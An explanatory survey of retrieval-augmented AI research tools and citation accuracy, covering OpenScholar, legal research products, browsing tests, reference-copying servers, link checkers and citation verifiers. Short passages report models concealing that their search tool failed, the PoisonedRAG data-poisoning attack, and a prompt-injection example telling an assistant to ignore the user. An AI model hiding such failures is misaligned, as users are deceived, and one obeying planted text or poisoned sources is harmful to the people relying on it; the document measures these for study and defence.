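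OpenScholar takes the 100 passages closest to the question from its own collection and runs a web search limited to academic sites. It also searches Semantic Scholar, which handles long questions poorly, so a language model first turns the question into keywords. The software keeps up to ten papers per keyword, favoring those with the most citations. A poor choice of keywords can spoil the results. For example, if the question is whether certain merchants paid wages in salt and the model searches for "salt wages", it will mostly find texts that mention salt, whether or not those merchants paid in it.

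These searches can return hundreds of passages. A second model, called a reranker, processes the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. Comparing embeddings is faster but cruder, because the software computes each passage's embedding before receiving the question. OpenScholar's reranker also uses citation counts, and the system keeps no more than three passages from any paper. The top ten passages go into the prompt, or the top five for questions about a single paper. Using citation counts favors well-known work, so an obscure study that answers the question could lose its place to a famous one that barely mentions the subject.

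Each passage in the prompt has a number, and the model puts these numbers after the claims they support. A model may still misread or ignore the right passage. In *NitiBench+*, models made mistakes even when they received the right sections of Thai law. If the passages do not answer the question, the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training and attach the number of the closest passage. The reader then sees a real source with a working link and has to open it to discover that it does not support the claim.

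Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the collection contains the needed work 90% of the time, the search finds it in 85% of those cases, the reranker keeps it in 90% of the cases where it was found, and the model reads it correctly in 90% of the cases where it was kept. The whole process then succeeds about 62% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9). In Choi and colleagues' experiments with AttriCite, the model lost more of the right papers when searching than when selecting from the results.

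Search tools can also fail, and model responses do not always mention it. In tests for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. A grader classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Later models still had the problem to different degrees. In a similar test for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that search was unavailable ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

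### Scientific literature

OpenScholar goes beyond the basic process by having the model revise its own answer:

1. The model writes a draft with numbered citations to the passages.
2. It writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that the draft covers only one type of experiment. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query.
3. The software fetches passages for that query, and the model rewrites the answer, dealing with one comment at a time.
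4. The model checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a source and adds missing citations.

If a model writes a claim from memory and adds the citation at the end, it may cite a passage that resembles the claim without supporting it. Revision can also make an answer worse. When Asai and colleagues used this process to create training examples, a language model rated the first draft above the final version about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the answer or made it repetitive.

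The OpenScholar team ran the system with GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 70B, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 130,000 examples, including drafts, comments and revisions from the larger Llama model. For comparison, they had the original models answer without retrieval and list the papers they had used. Between 78% and 90% of the papers GPT-4o listed did not exist, depending on the field. OpenScholar's citations lead to passages from its search results, so the model does not need to produce titles from memory.

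GPT-4o dates from 2024, and tests by Topaz and colleagues suggest that newer models invent fewer references even without retrieval. Retrieval therefore probably helps less today than the OpenScholar results suggest.

The following results are for 100 computer science questions. A language model scored each answer's correctness, mostly against a list of points that experts thought the answer should include. The citation score combines recall and precision, and a citation counts toward precision only if it is both relevant and necessary. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

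| Model and method | Correctness | Citation score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o, basic retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o, OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 44.9 | 0.0 | $0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, basic retrieval | 48.5 | 24.5 | $0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, OpenScholar | 52.5 | 45.9 | $0.01 |
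| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 41.9 | 0.0 | $0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 | $0.0001 |
| Trained 8B model, OpenScholar | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |

Retrieval improved citations far more than it improved correctness. But every citation score in the table is below 50, which means many claims still lacked proper support even though the cited papers existed. DR Tulu, a later system by some of the same researchers, did much better on a similar test.

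The complete system also beat basic retrieval with all three models. It searches more sources, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from revising the draft. For the 8B model, the extra training also contributed.

Retrieval did not help on every test. On questions about individual AI papers, GPT-4o scored 21.2 without retrieval and 18.3 with it. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, so the drop may reflect a change in style as much as a loss of accuracy.

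Asai and colleagues also asked 16 scientists to compare the systems' answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and more senior researchers, who had spent an average of 56 minutes on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used the trained 8B model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval about 31% of the time.

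Length probably explains part of this result. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human experts. The OpenScholar paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. Readers may prefer a fuller answer without checking whether its citations support it, so the comparison is better evidence of usefulness than of accuracy.

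The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes how the system has developed since. Ai2, the nonprofit research institute that built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, has made the passage index available through Semantic Scholar and based its newer research tools on the work. The researchers warn that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

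### Legal research tools

In law, a passage can match a question and still give the wrong answer because a later court or legislature has changed the rule. Two large legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, sell AI research tools that search their own databases of cases, statutes and commentary. Both have promoted these tools as a way to avoid the invented cases that general chatbots produce.

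Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of the tools in spring 2024, Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. They wrote and preregistered 202 questions. Some were general research questions, and others asked about a particular jurisdiction, a recent change in the law or a simple fact about a case. The rest contained a false assumption, to test whether the tool would correct it.

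The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. An answer that cited a real case but described it wrongly therefore counted as hallucinated. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in 17% of answers and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. These rates are per answer and include errors unrelated to citations, so they do not measure the share of cited cases that are fake.

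Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. Among complete answers, more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained hallucinations, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Ask Practical Law AI searches a smaller collection of practical guidance, which may explain why so many of its answers were incomplete.

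The paper's examples show failures at different points in the process. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the false premise and added further errors. Westlaw's tool had access to a legal database but still described a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

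Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate, compared with 42% in the study, and that the researchers had included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. Questions with false assumptions may be rarer in practice than in the test, but how a tool answers them matters to a lawyer who has misunderstood an unfamiliar area of law.

LexisNexis responded that its promise of hallucination-free citations applied only to citations that link to a document in its database. The study's results are compatible with that promise, because a linked case exists but the tool can still describe it wrongly or rely on it after another court has overruled it.

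The products and the models behind them have changed considerably since 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how the tools perform now. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialized legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and human lawyers on 200 questions. All four AI tools scored higher overall than the lawyers, and ChatGPT scored nearly as high as the specialized tools. The comparison did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it does not settle their dispute with Magesh and colleagues.

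### General assistants with and without browsing

The legal comparison involves different models as well as different collections, so it is hard to isolate the effect of retrieval. OpenAI's system cards, the safety and performance reports it publishes with new models, provide a cleaner test. For GPT-5, the company gave the same models the same questions with web browsing on and off.

The questions came from two public sets. Those in FActScore call for biographies of notable people, and those in LongFact call for detailed answers about specific things, such as a person or place, or about broad concepts. OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer. Another instance of o3, with web access, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure.

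With browsing, OpenAI found errors in 1.0% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies. Without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 3.7%. Other models and subjects show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Biographies, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | Broad concepts, browsing off | Broad concepts, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
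| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Browsing reduced errors in biographies by 73% to 86%. Models often fail to learn facts such as dates of birth and career details from their training text, but can easily look them up. Browsing made less difference for broad concepts, which models learn better because they appear in many documents. With browsing, o4-mini made slightly more errors on these, but the increase could be due to chance.

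gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors in biographies without browsing than o3 did with browsing. A weaker model with search is therefore not always more accurate than a stronger one without it, at least for fairly well-known people.

These rates may be too low, because the models used the web to write their answers and the grader used it to check them. If a model and the grader relied on the same inaccurate page, the grader would count the error as a true claim. This matters more for a popular historical story that many websites repeat than for a politician's date of birth.

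Error rates were also higher in answers to ordinary requests. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found minor or major errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims with browsing on, and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. OpenAI used an automatic grader to identify these errors, and humans who checked a sample of claims agreed with it 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

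Later system cards report progress but include less information about the effect of browsing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors in fewer than 1% of claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including legal questions, current events and academic essays. The essay result is encouraging for people who work with sources, but it covers claims in general, with no separate error rate for references.

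VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports that, compared with earlier models, GPT-5.3 Instant reduces hallucinations by 26.8% when it uses the web and by 19.7% when it relies on its own knowledge. Because both figures are comparisons with earlier models, they do not show how much browsing itself helps. If the earlier models made far fewer errors with browsing than without it, the 26.8% reduction could be smaller in percentage points than the 19.7% reduction.

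The hallucination sections of the most recent system cards focus on difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported an error, as does the card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of hard prompts. None of these sections compares the same model with browsing on and off, so the GPT-5 results are still the most informative about the effect of browsing, although stronger models have less room for improvement and may benefit less from it.

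### Choosing between a collection and the web

A curated collection limits what a model can read, which is both its main advantage and main weakness. OpenScholar's collection contains only open-access papers, so it leaves out most scholarly books and many journal articles. A commercial case-law database covers its field more fully, but only subscribers can use it. The web covers almost every subject, but a search may return only the abstract of a paywalled article, and many archival records are not online.

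A stored collection also goes out of date. OpenScholar's ends in October 2024, and Asai and colleagues used an earlier version that ended in January 2023 for most of their tests. OpenScholar also searches Semantic Scholar and the web, which can find newer papers. Web search is better for recent events, but recent pages can contain outdated information. For example, a summary of the law written last week may still cite an overruled case.

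The web contains many more unreliable sources than curated collections do. Several websites may repeat a false story from a single origin, and a model could easily treat the repetition as independent confirmation. Search results can also include non-existent works that Google Scholar lists because other papers have cited them. Assistants with web access sometimes invent web addresses even when their search results include real ones.

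Curation reduces these risks but does not remove them. Biomedical databases include retracted studies and, as the *Lancet* audit showed, papers with fabricated references. A search of such a database may return a passage that cites a fake work, and the model may then copy the reference.

Someone can also plant a false source. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five texts for each target question to a collection of millions. They wrote the texts to rank highly for that question and state a particular false answer, and models gave that answer about 90% of the time. The size of a collection therefore offers little protection, since the reranker passes only a few texts to the model. Controlling who can add documents matters more, but nobody can do that on the web.

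Planted text can also contain instructions instead of false facts, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain text telling the assistant to ignore the user's request and recommend a particular source. Newer models resist such attacks better. On OpenAI's test of malicious instructions in search results and other tool output, scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. In a separate set of attacks by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. However, resisting hidden instructions does not help a model recognize a wrong date on a well-written page.

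Cost depends more on how much text the model reads and how often it revises than on whether the text comes from a collection or the web. The full OpenScholar process cost about eight times as much per question as GPT-4o without retrieval, but less than a cent per question with the 8B model. PaperQA2, another literature review system, used GPT-4o to rank and summarize passages from full papers and cost between $0.30 and $2.30 per question. Its citation score on the computer science questions was 48.0, compared with 47.9 for OpenScholar's 8B model. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the collection, which could easily exceed the cost of running the model for a small archive or a specialized field.

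Many systems search both a curated collection and the web. OpenScholar, for example, adds results from academic websites to those from its own collection. For a question about Lübeck's sailors, an assistant could search a library's collection first and turn to selected websites only if it found nothing relevant. It would also need to be able to report that neither search had found an answer. Otherwise it may guess from its parametric knowledge, and the links beside its other claims would make the guess look better supported than it is.

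## Copying citation details and testing links before answering

A model that has searched for sources still generates its references one token at a time. The correct title and web address are in its prompt, so it doesn't have to recall them, but nothing forces its output to match them. It may replace an unusual name with a more common one, fill in a detail that the search result left out, or blend two similar records.

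Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered citation details when it wrote references using web search. The model changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad and invented page numbers when it could not find the real ones. Readers can usually still find a work when a name is misspelled, but one wrong character in a web address often makes the link useless.

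Some research systems divide the work among several models, which creates more opportunities for error. One model collects notes with citations, and another, the orchestrator, writes the report from them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which the orchestrator paraphrased a note about a 1992 Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter but dropped the citation. In another case, it took figures from a note that cited one World Bank document but cited a different one in the report.

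Developers can prevent or correct many of these errors before the reader sees the answer. Ordinary software can copy each reference from a stored record, or the model can test its links and replace any broken ones.

### Copying references from a database

Suppose a library catalogue lists the invented book *Salt and Power in the Baltic* as record 48213. The model cites the book by outputting that number, and software inserts the author, title and year from the catalogue. The model might choose the wrong number, but it cannot change the year or add a co-author.

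Szeider built a system of this kind for DBLP, a computer science bibliography with more than 6 million publications. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software, and works as follows:

1. A researcher gives the model a draft with informal references, such as "Devlin paper from 2018".
2. The model searches DBLP for each one, using approximate matching if the title or name is uncertain.
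3. The search returns matching records, each with a unique key. The model chooses one, or asks the researcher if several fit.
4. The model sends the key to a server, along with a short label that will identify the reference in the draft.
5. The server fetches the record directly from DBLP. If the key is invalid or DBLP does not respond within 10 seconds, the server returns an error and the model can try again.
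6. The server puts the label on the record and adds it to a collection.
7. Once the collection is complete, the server writes it to a bibliography file. The model receives only the file's location, so it has no chance to alter the contents.

Szeider compares this to adding items to an online shopping cart. The model still has to copy each key, so it sends the key right after finding it, when the key is recent in its prompt and a mistake is less likely. A miscopied key will usually match no record, though it could match another paper. Most other tools that export references return them to the model as text, and the model may change that text when repeating it.

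To test the system, Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP and reduced their details to vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to supply the full references using web search alone, using DBLP but writing the references itself, or using DBLP with the server copying the records. These are averages over three runs:

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, server copies |
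|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, complete and correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Access to DBLP was enough to eliminate wrong details in this test, even when the model wrote the references itself. Having the server copy them measurably improved only completeness, because the model often left out DOIs, volumes or page numbers. However, finding no errors in 312 references is compatible with a true rate of wrong details of up to about 1%. Copying by software keeps that rate at zero by design, as long as the record is correct.

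The test also favored DBLP. Every paper came from it, and its records were the answer key, so a copied record of the right paper was correct by definition. Historians have no comparable database for monographs, book chapters and archival documents, so a similar system would miss more of their sources.

About one reference in six was to the wrong paper, whichever method the model used. Szeider attributes this to descriptions that fit several papers. In normal use the model could ask the researcher which paper they meant, but the test did not allow this. These errors may be harder to notice when the server copies the record, because the reference is complete and leads to a real paper.

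### Pointers into supplied documents

*Citations*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a related feature for quoting passages. A developer sends Claude one or more documents along with a question, and software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. When Claude makes a claim from a document, it outputs a pointer, in a fixed format, to the supporting sentences. Software turns the pointer into the document's number, the passage's exact text and its location, which is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF.

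Because the software extracts the quotation from the document, the model cannot misquote it. In May 2026 Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In the November version of the page, Anthropic omits that sentence but describes the same process. It also warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or no citations, so a developer who needs a source for every item has to check that each has a citation.

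The feature cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. A historian would need to transcribe a photographed letter before Claude could cite it, and even an exact quotation would include any errors in the transcription.

An exact quotation with a valid pointer can also mislead. A model could quote a sentence that reports a claim a study later rejects, as in the earlier example of wages paid in salt.

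### Errors that copying leaves

If every reference comes from a stored record, the model cannot add a fabricated work to the list or distort the record's details. But it still writes the surrounding text, so it can make errors there. For example, although Szeider's server controls the bibliography file, the model could write in the draft that Lindqvist published the book in 1998, or mention an invented article without citing it.

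The database records may be wrong. Google Scholar, for example, has entries for works that don't exist, and software would copy those too. If the database lacks the right source, the model may still cite the closest match. Copying therefore prevents fabricated and distorted citations much better than it prevents citations that don't support the claim.

### Web addresses that never existed

Many AI answers cite web pages that have no catalogue record to copy. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links in such answers work. They examined ten systems' answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. Two were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The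 other eight were search-augmented models, which use web search to write a single answer.

The researchers tested each address as follows:

1. Software requests the page, identifying itself as an ordinary browser.
2. If the server returns an error or the connection fails, the link counts as non-working. The researchers made an exception for the "access forbidden" error, which publishers often send to automated visitors.
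3. For each non-working link, the software checks whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a copy from any date.
4. If it does, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it does not, the researchers classify the address as hallucinated.

| System | Addresses | Non-working | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
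| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Between 3% and 13% of the addresses apparently never existed. The combined rate was 10.7% for the deep research agents and 4.8% for the search-augmented models. This difference comes entirely from Gemini, which supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and averaged 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the search-augmented models, so deep research doesn't necessarily produce more invented links.

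Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine parts of several retrieved web addresses into a plausible new one. OpenAI's agent may have avoided this by citing only pages it had visited, but the researchers could not inspect either system to check. In the four smaller sets of GPT answers, none of the non-working links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models wrote those addresses from memory, although each set had fewer than 40 such links.

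The test can make hallucination rates too low, because an invented address counts as working if the site responds with a normal page instead of an error. It can also make them too high, because a real page counts as hallucinated if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, so the rates are not necessarily the lower bounds that the researchers describe.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, non-existent addresses from 1,507 sites to measure how often this second problem occurs. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned code 200, which means success. A test based on these codes would miss about one in eight invented citations if they were spread evenly across similar sites.

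Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 web addresses, 8.2% did not work. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and was 8.3% in history. The researchers took these addresses from the search data that came with each response, which can include pages the answer never cites. The results therefore partly reflect outdated search indexes, and the published figures do not separate stale links from invented ones.

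### Testing links while writing

The same team released a link-testing tool called urlhealth, which a model can use while answering. The process works as follows:

1. The model searches the web and proposes sources for its answer.
2. It sends their addresses to the tool.
3. The tool labels an address live if the server reports success. If the server reports that the page does not exist, the label is "dead" when the Wayback Machine has a copy and "likely hallucinated" when it does not. Any other response gets the label "unknown".
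4. The model replaces or removes the flagged links and can test the new ones.

The *urlhealth* tool is only 83 lines of code and does not need another language model. According to its page on PyPI, a repository for Python software, it also returns the address of any archived copy, which the model could cite instead of a dead page.

Rao and colleagues gave the tool to the three newer models and tested them on 435 ExpertQA questions:

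| Model | Non-working before | Non-working after | Unknown after | Links per question after | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 11.1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 9.7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 18.4 | 4 |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper puts dead and likely hallucinated links at 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. It covers every address the models proposed, including any they later dropped. Counting dropped addresses could explain why the figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini are higher, but not why Claude's is lower.

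The researchers also collected fewer links per question from GPT-5.1 in this test, an average of 11.1 compared with 46.4 without the tool on the larger set of questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from counting fewer links, not from correcting bad ones. Counting only the links in the final answer, with and without the tool, would give a clearer estimate.

A model also has to act on the results. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A developer could instead have software delete flagged links, but the claims beside them would then have no source.

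Between 10% and 20% of links remained unclassified. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the earlier ExpertQA results in an automated browser. Of these, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or other block on a working site, and 11% were dead. They conclude that 89% were not dead, but a block shows only that the site works, because a publisher that refuses automated visitors may send the same refusal for an invented article as for a real one. Many of the blocked links led to academic publishers, so the tool is least informative for many of the sources scholars most need to check.

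Links that the tool labels live can also be useless. In Zhang's tests, an automatic classifier judged that 20.9% of the pages returned with a success code lacked their main content. Some were error pages, and others contained only menus or a test to block automated visitors. A review of a sample suggested that the classifier somewhat overestimated this share.

Zhang found that simple checks catch most of these cases. Software can flag a page that contains fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the site's homepage, or closely resembles the site's response to a random address. Together, these checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Adding these checks to a link-testing tool would make its "live" label more reliable, but Zhang did not test whether this improves a model's citations.

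### Links in newer systems

Rao and colleagues tested systems from 2025 or earlier, and later measurements show fewer broken links. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 user prompts to models released between February and May 2026. Using Rao and colleagues' categories, they classified 1% to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated. The prompts came from everyday conversations, not long research tasks, so the lower rate may reflect easier questions as well as better systems.

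From less than 1% to 5% of the cited addresses did not appear in the search results, which suggests that the models wrote them from memory. But some of the addresses classified as hallucinated did come from the search results, so the model did not invent them. They may have belonged to real pages that disappeared without being archived, in which case the Wayback Machine test overstates how often models make up addresses.

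*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents built on 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. The researchers did not check the failed links against an archive, so their results do not show how many of them were invented.

But a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. An automatic judge found that the cited page supported the claim in only 47.7% of GPT-5.4's citations, and in 39% to 77% across the 11 models. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve and found that 30.6% misrepresented the source, though nearly all of these would have passed a link test.

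## Checking that a cited work exists

A link test can check only references that have a web address, and many references to books, chapters and older articles have none. A citation verifier is a program that looks up a reference's title, authors and other details and judges whether they match a real record. It works on any finished text, so authors, conferences and courts can use it. Its detection rate is the share of bad citations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of correct citations that it flags.

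### From a reference to a verdict

Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free web tool with a simple design, released in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. The user pastes in a reference, or a list of them in BibTeX, a format that stores the title, authors, year and other details in separate fields. The software removes any formatting commands.
2. It searches Crossref, the registry of DOIs, and retrieves the three best matches. If Crossref returns nothing, it tries Semantic Scholar.
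3. It compares the title of each match with the reference.
4. It checks whether the family name of each author in the record appears in the reference. It also looks for capitalized words in the reference that match no author, title word or journal, since these may be invented authors.
5. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100, or any detail looks wrong, it searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as well and compares the author lists. At least two authors who appear in all three databases add 10 points.
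6. It combines the scores and subtracts penalties for mismatches. A reference that scores above 80 counts as verified, and the others get the label "partial match" or "mismatch".

Verifiers that accept a whole paper as a PDF must first find the reference list, separate the references and split each into fields. Mistakes at this stage can make a real work look fake. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found in *Source or It Didn't Happen* that a parser with fixed rules extracted authors correctly 85.6% of the time. Having a language model reread the text raised the figure to 98.2%.

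To compare titles, CheckIfExist converts both to lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, and counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer title

A high title similarity score does not prove that a reference is correct. Suppose a model cites a hypothetical book, *Salt and Power in the Baltic*, as *Salt and Power in the Balkans*. With four changes in 24 characters, the titles are 83% similar, but they name different regions.

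When the title scores above 80 but the authors score below 90, the tool calculates

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

If a record has four authors and the reference lists only two of them, the author score is 50. With a perfect title match, the confidence is 100 − 25 = 75 before any penalties, which is too low to count as verified. If a reference adds Holm as an author of Lindqvist's book, it still includes every author in the record, so its author score is 100. Only the search for unmatched capitalized words can detect the added name, and it subtracts 10 to 20 points.

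A low score may mean that the work does not exist or that the databases do not include it. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. A real monograph from 1994 could easily have no DOI, so a Crossref search might not find it.

### References that no record confirms

CiteTracer, the tool that Li and colleagues built, has a separate verdict for doubtful cases. It starts with a cache of references it has already verified, then follows any links in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources at once and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the reference. If some details still do not match, language models compare them field by field and choose one of three verdicts:

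- Real, if the details match or differ only in format, such as initials instead of first names.
- Hallucinated, if the evidence contradicts a detail or the tool finds no sign of the work.
- Potential, if the evidence cannot settle the matter. Examples include "Kate" for "Katherine", a blog post that no scholarly database would list, and page numbers that no database records.

The team tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references, most of them with a single altered detail or none. CiteTracer caught 1,154 of 1,156 hallucinated references and wrongly labeled 34 of 1,023 real ones (3.3%) as hallucinated. That share rose to 6.8% when it read the references from PDFs. In its final step, CiteTracer uses a differently instructed model for each kind of discrepancy. Replacing these with one general judge cut the score for recognizing doubtful cases from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

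*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) instead grades how serious an error is. The tool retrieves the closest record, and a language model scores the match from 0 to 10. A reference that scores at least 7.25 counts as correct, one below 1.25 counts as fabricated, and anything in between counts as a real work with wrong details. The team chose these cutoffs using 190 physics references and tested them on another 792. The tool put 88.9% of those in the right category. Without the tool, the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, categorized 70.1% correctly from memory and 81.6% with ordinary web search. The main remaining difficulty was telling correct references from slightly wrong ones. Fabricated works were easy to recognize, but GPT-4o-mini had written all of them, and other models' fabrications may be harder to detect.

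A verifier's false-positive rate on a test built from generated errors may not carry over to real manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one test with generated errors and another with 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 were wrong. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the generated test but 48% of the correct ones in the real manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the correct references in the generated test and 26% in the real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues describe the two tests as consistent despite these differences.

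The CiteAudit tool searches the web and, if that fails, crawls Google Scholar and publishers' pages. It accepts a reference only if the title, authors, venue and identifier all match what it finds, though it allows some differences for preprints that later appeared in journals. On real manuscripts, it caught 95% of the bad references and flagged 5.2% of the correct ones.

In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) also try to identify the work the author meant to cite. One reference in their test gave the title of a real paper on molecular data, but seven of the ten authors it listed were not among the paper's 13. An editor can correct such a reference but must remove one to an invented work.

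CiteAnchor decides separately whether a reference is wrong and whether the evidence points to a single real work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught 81% of the bad references in Shi and colleagues' real manuscripts and flagged 1.9% of the correct ones. CiteAudit's procedure with the same model caught 77% and flagged 4.2%.

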